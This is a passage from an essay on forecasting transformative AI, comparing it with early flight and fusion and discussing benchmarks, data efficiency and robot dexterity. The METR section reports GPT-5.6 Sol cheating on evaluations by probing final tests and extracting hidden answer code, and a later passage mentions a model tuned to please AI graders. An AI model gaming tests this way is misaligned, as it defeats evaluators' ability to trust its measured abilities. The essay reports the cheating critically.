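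This product is a better key variable than anything AI has. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the best value achieved doubled roughly every two years. In 1996 the Japanese machine JT-60U, which held its fuel with magnets, reached about half the required value. On that trend, a machine would have passed the threshold before 2000, but no magnetic machine had done so by the end of 2025. The next big step needed a much larger machine, ITER in France, which is still under construction and isn't due to use tritium until 2039.

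Lasers have done better by this measure. The National Ignition Facility in California passed the threshold in 2021. In December 2022 it produced 3.15 million joules of fusion energy from 2.05 million joules of laser light, and by April 2025 it had produced 8.6 million from about 2.1 million. Yet the lasers draw some 300 million joules from the grid for each shot, and a power station would have to fire several times a second. Landgrebe and Smith gave controlled fusion with a positive energy output as an example of something impossible with present technology. Four months after their book came out, the facility got more energy from fusion than the laser light delivered, but still far less than the electricity the lasers used.

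Physicists knew the target but not how to reach it, because turbulence carries heat out of a magnetic machine and they can't calculate the loss from theory accurately enough to design a reactor. To design ITER, they used a scaling law fitted to earlier machines, in which the confinement time τ grows almost as the square of the machine's radius. Fusion researchers also learn about large machines from small ones, but each large machine takes decades and costs billions.

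The time and money a trial takes explain the difference between flight and fusion better than the state of the theory does. The Wrights could test their wings quickly and cheaply in a homemade wind tunnel. AI researchers can test a small network in hours, but the largest training runs take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers can also learn much less from small trials about what large networks will be able to do, because the measure that carries over best between sizes is the error in predicting text.

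## What counts as success in flight and in intelligence

Fusion researchers can measure their progress against a numerical target. The pioneers of flight had a simpler test, since anyone could see whether a machine stayed up. Nobody has an equivalent test for intelligence. Chess has an exact score, but most of what people call thinking does not. Critics of the flight argument conclude that it compares a clearly defined problem with one that nobody has defined.

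### Who flew first?

The test for flight was less clear than this reply suggests, because people argued for decades about who had flown first. In 1890 Clément Ader's first steam machine, the *Éole*, rose about twenty centimetres and travelled some fifty metres. Ader later claimed to have flown 300 metres in his 1897 machine, but the French army's report, published in 1910, recorded no such flight. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres near Paris in November 1906, and many Brazilians still regard him as the first to fly. He took off on wheels in front of official observers, whereas the Wright brothers had used a launching rail and a strong headwind in 1903. From 1904 they usually also used a falling weight to pull the machine along the rail.

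Orville Wright set out what he thought the brothers had achieved. A machine carrying a man had raised itself into the air by its own power, had flown forward without losing speed, and had landed at a point as high as the one it started from. This is a good definition, but he wrote it after the event, and other definitions give the credit to other people:

| Flight | What happened | Definition that makes it the first |
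|---|---|---|
| Ader, 1890 | A hop of about 50 metres | A machine leaves the ground under its own power with a person aboard |
| Wright, 1903 | 852 feet in 59 seconds | Orville's three conditions |
| Wright, 1905 | 24 miles in 39 minutes | The pilot can turn, circle and stay up for as long as the fuel lasts |
| Santos-Dumont, 1906 | 220 metres | A machine takes off without outside help and flies over 100 metres before official observers |

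The longest quarrel was about Langley's *Aerodrome*. In 1914 his old institution, the Smithsonian, let Glenn Curtiss rebuild it. Curtiss was an aircraft maker whom the Wrights had sued over their patent. He changed the wings, bracing and controls, added floats, and made a few short hops over a lake. The Smithsonian then exhibited the machine as the first aeroplane *capable* of sustained flight with a person aboard. Orville Wright protested for years, and in 1928 he sent the 1903 Flyer to a museum in London. The Smithsonian finally acknowledged Curtiss's changes in 1942, and the Flyer went on display there in 1948, after Orville's death.

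These disputes were about credit and had little effect on whether people believed in aeroplanes. Wilbur Wright convinced people in France in 1908 by flying in circles in front of crowds, and on the last day of the year he stayed up for more than two hours, which counted as flight under any definition. A vague standard causes trouble mainly while machines are close to it. If AI goes far beyond people at most kinds of work, few will care which definition of intelligence it met first. But forecasters have to name a date, and the date depends on the definition whenever a machine stays near the threshold for several years.

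### The catapult

A definition of success can also be precise but wrong. *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* (George, 2017) describes a comic strip about a flight researcher who ignores birds, writes down an objective function for flight (the score a design should maximise), and ends up with a catapult. Dileep George, who was building AI at the company Vicarious, concedes that a catapult is useful and sometimes better than flying.

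If success in flight were measured by distance travelled without touching the ground, a large medieval trebuchet would outperform the Wright Flyer. The trebuchet could throw a stone about 300 metres, while the Flyer's best flight in 1903 covered 260 metres. Orville's definition excludes the trebuchet because the stone has no power of its own and loses speed along the way.

George thought AI researchers were building the equivalent of catapults. A DeepMind program had played the video game *Breakout* at what its makers called human level, but George and his colleagues found that it played much worse after a change as small as adjusting the brightness of the screen. He wanted researchers to reserve "human-level" for tests that require learning from a few examples, coping with situations unlike those in training, and handling new tasks. These conditions define success for intelligence, as Orville's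 did for flight. Human brains meet them, so George used the brain to decide what a machine should do. He also used it as a guide to how the machine should do it, but someone can accept his conditions without accepting that advice.

Critics of AI often add such conditions after a machine has met the old ones. *Bio-inspired AI* (2024), a review of what AI might take from biology, complains that the goalpost moves whenever a new tool passes the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Shannon foresaw that people would respond to a chess machine this way. Sometimes this is only stubbornness, but a person who defines flight as "travels through the air" may honestly realize, when she first sees a catapult, that she meant something else.

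### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid the catapult by scoring a machine on every possible task at once. In 2007 they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions.
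- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game, a maze or a job.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment.
- Σ means adding this up over every environment that a program could produce.

The weight 2^(−K) favours simple environments. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Raising the reward from 0.98 to 0.99 in the first adds about ten times as much to the score as raising it from 0 to 1 in the second. An agent that can do only one thing, however well, gets a low score because it fails in nearly every other environment.

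Nobody can calculate this score. Finding K requires showing that no shorter program produces the same environment, but some shorter programs never stop, and Turing proved that no program can always tell which ones will. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and each may involve an endless series of actions. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure by generating random short programs, stopping those that ran too long, and averaging an agent's rewards over the rest. This let them rank simple learning programs.

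A second problem, which unlimited computing power would not solve, is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable choice of language can give any program a score as close as one likes to the top or the bottom of the scale. Changing the language can therefore change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent, whereas switching from miles to kilometres an hour never changes which of two aeroplanes is faster.

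The formula still refutes the claim that nobody can say even roughly what intelligence is. But a builder can't test her machine against it as the Wrights tested their gliders in the wind.

### Bird-level and human-level

Some neuroscientists object to the flight argument because AI and aviation have different aims. Zador, Escola and colleagues, a group of 27 researchers that includes the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, make this objection in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022). NeuroAI is research that joins neuroscience with AI. They quote the common claim that engineers don't study birds to build better planes, and reply that early aviators did study birds. More importantly, nobody in aeronautics is trying to reach "bird-level" flight, while a major goal of AI is to reach or exceed human-level intelligence. An engineer who wanted a machine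 to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would do well to study how birds do it.

In 2022, Zador and colleagues proposed a different goal for AI, the embodied Turing test. A researcher builds an artificial animal, as a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world, and compares its behaviour with the real animal's. The artificial animal passes if nobody can tell the two apart. Each species has its own version of the test, so an artificial beaver would have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would begin with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates, using video recordings of real animals and detailed models of their skeletons and muscles. Zador and colleagues wrote that no AI was close to passing at the time.

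Researchers who wanted to build animal skills first expected those skills to take most of the work. Perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought is recent, so they thought the last step to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. But language models learned to write programs and prove theorems while robots still lagged behind animals in handling objects. This doesn't prove that animal skills are unnecessary for everything else, but anyone who puts them first has to explain how AI could do so much abstract work before it matched animals at them.

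The test also makes copying part of success. A machine that built better dams than a beaver, or built them differently, would fail because an observer could tell it apart from a beaver, just as a Boeing would fail the same test for geese. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) also requires the activity inside the model to match the activity in a brain as closely as one individual's brain matches another's. That requirement is sensible for the paper's aim of finding good models of biological intelligence. Using either test to forecast transformative AI would be a mistake, because people define transformative AI by its effects.

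To connect animal skills with work that has large effects, a critic has to argue that the work depends on the skills. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Bing Brunton suggests that a body may be necessary for intelligence, because the only systems that everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but someone in 1850 could have used the same reasoning to suggest that flapping was necessary for powered flight, because everything that flew under its own power flapped.

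Alexey Guzey, a science writer, answered this kind of criticism in 2022 with a satire written partly by GPT-3. The narrator is tired of friends who keep showing him videos of planes. He points out that no plane can catch a goat and throw it off a cliff like an eagle, push a rival's eggs out of a nest like a cuckoo chick, or hold steady in a gale like a hummingbird. He concludes that planes are decades away from "general flight" and that the jobs of birds are safe, and adds that pigeons can retrain as pilots if planes do improve.

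The joke works because everybody knows that planes changed travel and war without any of these skills. Pigeons did lose the job of carrying messages, but mainly to the telegraph and radio, which had even less in common with birds. A list of things a machine can't do is therefore little help in predicting its effects until someone shows which of them the valuable jobs require. For planes, those jobs were carrying people, cargo and bombs, and none of them required the skills that planes lacked. Paid work is much more varied. A lawyer may spend a minute looking up a rule and a week working out what the client really wants, so an AI that can only look up rules could handle only a small part of the job. Guzey's satire supports the argument for planes but leaves open which human skills AI would need.

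### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

Several recent tests are designed to meet conditions like George's. ARC Prize, a non-profit, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its test ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all the games.

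The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level:

score = (actions a person needs ÷ actions the AI needs)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25 percent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 percent, so trying everything earns very little. The time and computation the AI spends thinking between actions don't count. Later levels have more weight. The Decoder reports that the human figure is the second-best result among ten first-time players, while ARC Prize's later account uses the median of those who finished the level, which is easier to beat.

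All the leading models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries its replies back. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down from one move to the next. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7 percent with this harness, compared with 35.2 percent with the standard one.

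| Model | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 percent | 38.3 percent, in OpenAI's own test |
| Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic | 30.2 percent | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 percent | 99.9 percent |

The comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent, but those scores come from two different tests, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. On the same test, the gain is still large, from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in a few months.

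Deciding which harnesses are fair raises a question similar to the one about the Wrights' launching rail and Curtiss's repairs to the *Aerodrome*, which is how much help a machine can have before the achievement belongs partly to the helper. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out software that was built for this test or contains knowledge about it, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. That seems the right line. An earlier experiment shows the problem with software built for the test. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game that the harness's makers knew and 0 percent on one that they didn't.

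An AI could also score 62.7 percent by finishing every level with about 26 percent more actions than a person, or by playing 63 percent of the levels perfectly and failing the rest. ARC Prize found that leading models come closer to the second pattern. Once a model works out the rules of a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

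People are far ahead on cost, so the winner depends on the measure, as it does when comparing an albatross with a 747. Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize called the result a milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world mostly doesn't. There is also some sign that developers train models for the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined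 rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this fits training on similar puzzles, but his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures success in a unit that everyone understands. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon:

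1. Human experts carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks several times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task took people.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

Suppose a model has an eight-hour horizon and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It then succeeds at 67 percent of four-hour tasks and 33 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. It reaches 80 percent only on tasks of two hours or less. Task length is the time the work takes a person, and the model may finish in minutes.

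In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task Sol hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the final tests would check, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR then had to decide how to score those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
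|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

At forty hours a week, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating left no data for several of the long tasks, which determine the curve. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

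Cheating on a test raises the same problem as launching an aircraft by catapult, except that the machine devises the aid itself. Sol found a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. A wing in a wind tunnel can't find out what the balance measures and arrange to satisfy it. As models get better at finding such gaps, their scores may become harder to interpret just when people most want to know them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

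Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale with equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but one more point on a benchmark may be a trivial or an enormous gain in ability. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, so claims that AI is improving exponentially or has hit a wall lack a proper basis. Hours measure the task rather than the model's ability, and nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as big a step in ability as going from a hundred to two hundred.

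Companies have begun to measure success on their own work instead. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The October rates imply a 50 percent horizon of perhaps two or three hours, several times shorter than the lowest of METR's estimates for Sol, a model older than those OpenAI had by October. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent in writing the code that runs finished models.

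In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes this gap as evidence against forecasts that extrapolate METR's curve. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier, and that the gap grew between June and October. He is right that the two measures are not interchangeable, but OpenAI's figures are its own estimates and cover one company's research. Those figures also doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks, which suggests that progress has not stopped.

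Users apply a still looser standard: whether they got what they wanted. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user asked for. He also thinks it is very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly. Most of the reactions he collected were negative, even though the model scored near the top of the published benchmarks.

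## Data efficiency and skilled hands as tests of the argument

People who expect a long wait for transformative AI usually point to abilities that AI lacks. Under Kokotajlo's two-part test, a missing ability is a reason to expect a long wait only if transformative AI needs it and engineers won't obtain it soon. People learn from far less experience than machines do, and they do things with their hands that robots have failed to do for decades. Both abilities are better candidates for passing this test than feathers were in the case of flight.

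### Kokotajlo's bad and good versions of the objection

Data efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. Kokotajlo gives a bad and a good version of the objection from data efficiency. In the bad version, a person who learned as slowly as a machine would be severely disabled, so transformative AI must be far off. He answers that a bird as energy-inefficient as an aeroplane would soon die, yet aeroplanes work.

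The good version, which he adapted from an argument by Cotra, tries to pass both parts of the test:

1. Some jobs supply plenty of data, such as driving trucks or working in a call centre, but AI that did only these jobs wouldn't be transformative.
2. Transformative AI would run companies, lead armies and design chips. A slow learner would make expensive mistakes in these jobs, and the world might change before it had learned them.
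3. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people, and have failed.
4. Larger networks learn more efficiently, but on the trend they would still be behind people after growing hundreds of times larger.
5. Efficient learning shouldn't require a network as large as a brain. If researchers can't make small networks learn efficiently after decades of trying, one more decade probably won't be enough for large ones.

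Kokotajlo hadn't checked these claims. He made them up as examples of what would persuade him if true, and he suspected some were false.

### A child's words and a model's

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, an eighteen-year-old has heard 36 to 126 million. The table compares the higher figure with the amount of text used to train three kinds of model.

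| Learner | Words | Compared with the eighteen-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Person aged 18 | up to 126 million | 1 |
| BabyLM model, larger budget | 98 million | 0.8 |
| BERT, 2018 | over 3 billion | about 25 times |
| Llama 3, 2024 | about 11 trillion | about 90,000 times |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the training data for Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens, which is about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need about 1.6 million years to hear that many.

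The comparison leaves out reading, which might add 5 million words a year for someone who reads an hour a day. It also leaves out everything a child sees and touches. Including either would not come close to closing the gap in words, but sight and touch might explain part of it.

BabyLM is a yearly contest, first held in 2023, that tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Teams may use 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, the latter being roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. For the first contest, the organisers collected text from ten sources. More than half was transcribed or scripted speech, including film subtitles, which made up 31 percent of the total. Only about 5 percent was speech addressed to children, because fewer than 10 million words of it were available.

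The main grammar test gives a model pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The organisers also test other language skills. In the first contest, the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

That result doesn't close the gap. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared models from several contests and related studies, and found that the models generally did worse than people on tests of grammar. They also object that most of the models read their text several times. Ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The organisers defended repetition by arguing that people replay memories, but the contest now allows at most ten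 passes. It sets no limit on computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes, so teams can still use more of it to make up for a lack of data.

Teams that copied childhood more closely have seldom gained by it. Many ordered the training text from simple to complex, roughly as a child's input is, but this brought no consistent improvement. Only about 10 percent of the 2024 winner's training mixture was speech to children, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used none. The 2025 model learned by filling in blanks in sentences, with fewer blanks where the missing word was easy to guess. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that teams that added images did no better than the organisers' baseline models, and that teams that let a model learn by interacting with a larger one did no better than teams that used text alone.

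This is good evidence for the no-copying claim, at least for grammar, but it gives little reason to think anyone could train a useful chatbot on so little text. A hundred million words is about a thousand books, too few to contain much medicine, law and programming.

### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a fairer comparison, because a person and a program can practise for the same time. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues gave their program EfficientZero two hours of play on each of a set of old Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100 percent, its average was 194 percent and its median was 109 percent. The median is the better guide, because a few very high scores raised the average. It shows that the program roughly matched or beat the tester on about half the games. DQN, an earlier program from DeepMind,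 had a median of 96 percent after 500 times as much play, or about 39 days per game.

EfficientZero built on DeepMind's MuZero, to which Ye and colleagues made three changes:

1. MuZero learned to predict the results of its moves mainly from rewards, which are single numbers and often rare. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next screen, in the form of several hundred numbers, with what actually appears, so every moment of play teaches it something.
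2. It predicts the total reward over the next few moments rather than the reward at each one. In the tennis game *Pong*, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say at exactly which moment the point will be lost.
3. When it learns from old games, it uses its current model to estimate what would have followed, since it would no longer play the way it did then.

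The data needed for this level of play fell 500-fold in about six years, counting from DeepMind's best-known paper on DQN in 2015. EfficientZero's result came in the same year as Kokotajlo's essay, and it counts against steps 3 and 5 of the good version, because small networks did become much more efficient. But Atari games are simple and keep score, and EfficientZero had to learn each one separately, whereas a person who has learned one bat-and-ball game usually picks up the next one faster.

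### Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's zebra

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", doesn't approve of language models, even though they use enormous amounts of computation. When Patel asked him in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025 what they lacked, he answered that they copy what people say instead of finding out what happens when they act. Ordinary conversation doesn't tell a model whether its answer was right, and the model doesn't change if the reply is unexpected. Sutton thinks that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake language models, which depend on a limited supply of human writing.

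Sutton took animals as his example. Nobody shows a squirrel the right action at each moment; it tries things and sees what follows. He thinks understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is a thin layer on top. Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that no one could work them all out alone, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

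Andrej Karpathy, an early researcher at OpenAI, thinks Sutton overlooks what animals are born with. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), he points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes because evolution has already prepared its brain. It couldn't do this if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random, as a program learning purely from trial and error would. AI companies can't rerun evolution, so they train a network to predict internet text before they let it learn by trial and error. Karpathy calls this first stage "our crappy evolution."

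If he is right, the table of words is unfair to the models, because it counts their preparation but not the child's. But the child's inheritance has to fit in the genome's 750 million bytes. Llama 3's training text would take up roughly 60 trillion bytes, about 80,000 times as much. Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, made a related point to Karpathy the following month: evolution seems to supply a way of learning, whereas text supplies knowledge. Karpathy answered that training on text does both, because a network learns facts and also develops general methods for spotting and continuing patterns. He suspects that models would be better if they remembered fewer of the facts.

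People learn more efficiently than language models, even allowing for what they inherit. Evolution produced a good learner over an enormous number of lives, while AI companies have given a worse learner far more to read. Karpathy ends by suggesting that language models may be to animals what planes are to birds, permanently different but still able to change the world.

### Did AI need to learn like a child?

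In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that only about one in ten human contestants matched. When Patel raised this, Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. Software is similar to mathematics, since a programmer can run the code to see whether it works.

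Kokotajlo's good version listed writing AI theory papers among the jobs that would require human data efficiency. OpenAI's agents can't do all of that job, but according to the company's own figures, they already do a good deal of research work without learning as efficiently as a person.

A model can also learn quickly once its training is over, as GPT-6 Astra did with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Patel calculates that a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters keeps about 0.07 bits for each token it reads in training. When it reads a document from a user, it holds about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, some 35 million times as much. Not all of that memory is useful information, but the difference helps to explain why a model remembers a book hazily if it has read it only in training, and does much better when it is given a chapter to read.

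But the model loses this working memory when the session ends. In October 2025 Karpathy gave this as one reason agents couldn't replace an employee, because you can't tell them something and expect them to remember it. Developers partly get around this by having models save notes in files and read them later. Karpathy thought the remaining problems were solvable but would take about a decade, an estimate he based on intuition from fifteen years in the field.

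Step 2 of the good version, about companies and armies, also doesn't account for a company running many copies of one model. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but 10,000 copies do the job at once and the developer trains the model on everything they encounter. The model then learns ten times as fast as one person. This works for jobs like accounting, where thousands of firms have similar work, but not for leading an army, because there aren't 10,000 wars to learn from. It also doesn't make the early mistakes any less damaging.

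AI therefore doesn't need data efficiency to transform the world through mathematics, software or research that a computer can check. For AI that would run companies or command armies, Kokotajlo's good version of the argument is still plausible, but nobody has shown that it is right. The case that data efficiency won't arrive soon is weaker than it was in 2021, because machines have learned to pick up a new game quickly. Learning a job over months and retaining it is a harder problem, and Karpathy's estimate of a decade for that is a reasonable guess.

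### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed what is now called Moravec's paradox: it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has had far longer to improve perception and movement than abstract reasoning, so people perceive and move without apparent effort but still reason badly.

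This may be why people find walking easy, but using it to predict how long engineers will take means judging by how long evolution took, as the *New York Times* did for flying machines. Part of the paradox has also since disappeared. Computers now recognise speech and label images well, though evolution took a very long time to produce both kinds of perception. They learned to do this from large collections of recordings and pictures that people had transcribed or labelled.

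Hands have been much harder. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a student at MIT, used a computer-controlled arm and hand to stack blocks. The gripper with two parallel fingers, developed a few years later, is still the most common robot hand, according to Brooks in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. One German company sells more than a thousand varieties. Brooks, who has built robots for decades and sold thousands to factories, wrote in September 2025 that no one had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. To illustrate the missing dexterity, he cites his colleague Benjie Holson's list of tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

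Sixty-five years of work on robot hands is better evidence of difficulty than the age of the skill, because it is evidence about machines.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Companies such as Figure and Tesla want humanoid robots to do any manual job a person can do. They plan to train them largely on video of people at work. Brooks argues that this will fail:

1. Learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language.
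2. In each case engineers first prepared the data in a form that kept what mattered. They split sound into bands of frequency, a technique that came from telephone engineering. They arranged pixels in a grid and gave the network a structure based on the visual cortex. They divided text into tokens.
3. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. People have no established way to record a touch, store it, send it to someone else or play it back.
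4. Skilled hands depend on touch.
5. So robots that learn only from video won't become dexterous.

Step 4 has good support. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. They come in four types, some of which respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Researchers have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch. People can do a lot with their hands in the dark, as The Robot Report points out, so they don't rely on vision alone. In a video that Brooks describes, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she drops matches, can't pick one up from the table, and takes four times as long.

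But she does light it. She had also learned the task with touch before losing that sense, as one of Brooks's readers pointed out, and a machine that never had touch might learn to use other signals. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she has a remarkably independent life but couldn't do factory work or nursing in the usual way. His example of what touch makes possible is reaching into a bag without looking and pulling out the right object.

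His conclusion is also narrower than his title. When readers suggested infrared, ultrasound or other sensors, he said he wasn't arguing against any of them, only against the plan to rely on ordinary cameras.

### Video, simulation and a missing internet of touch

The companies argue that a humanoid sees from a person's height and moves roughly as a person does, so it can learn directly from video of everyday life. Tesla has its workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up. The usual alternative, in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, is slow and gives the operator little or no sense of touch. Holson puts its precision at one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels.

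One of Brooks's readers made the best argument for training robots on video. Sceptics used to say that a machine could never master language from text alone, since words refer to things the machine has never seen or felt. Language models did master it, so perhaps robots can learn to use their hands without touch data. The reader then replied that language models had the whole internet to learn from, and no comparable body of data exists for hand movements.

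A thousand workers who each record themselves for 2,000 hours a year would produce 2 million hours annually, roughly nineteen childhoods' worth of waking time. If robots learned as efficiently as children, that would be plenty. If they needed 90,000 childhoods' worth, as Llama 3 did for words, recording it would take those workers about 4,700 years. Existing video would help, and folding a shirt may need far less practice than learning English does. But data efficiency matters more for hands than for language, because the companies can't just collect what people have already written down.

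Simulation is another way to get the practice. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube using about 13,000 years of simulated practice, in which the friction, the cube's size and many other details varied at random. The idea was that the real world would then be just one more variation. The real hand solved the cube 60 percent of the time from a scramble that took 15 turns to undo, and 20 percent of the time from the hardest scrambles, which took 26. It did this without a sense of touch, although cameras tracked its fingertips and sensors inside the cube reported how the faces had turned. So touch isn't needed for every task that takes nimble fingers, but the result covered only one object under laboratory conditions.

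In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots with two arms and simple grippers could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robots had learned partly from their own attempts and partly from people who took over when the robots went wrong. This training is closer to Sutton's idea of learning than to copying from video, and it required neither fingers nor a sense of touch. But these are only three kinds of task, and Brooks complains that robot hands' impressive performances on one task don't carry over to others.

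University laboratories are working on touch. In one MIT project, a person wears a device with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own, and moves both together. The robot's fingers record touch while the wearer feels some of the force on the robot hand's joints. Brooks considers this a step forward but far from the human sense of touch.

### Which kinds of AI need hands

AI would not need hands to change the world through software, mathematics or surveillance. Hands matter more for Karnofsky's other descriptions of transformative AI. An AI that did everything scientists do, unaided, would have to run experiments, though engineers could build many laboratories around simpler machines. An AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs would need to farm, build, clean and care for people, and about a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture alone. The wage-based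 version of that description is easier to meet without hands, since office work pays better.

Even manual work may not need human hands. Suction cups have become common in warehouses, and Brooks reports that the soft packaging used for home deliveries has developed alongside them so that the cups can grip it more easily. Similarly, people built airports to suit aeroplanes, which can't land on branches as birds do. Companies that want robots to take over existing jobs without changing the workplace have a much harder task, which does require something close to human dexterity.

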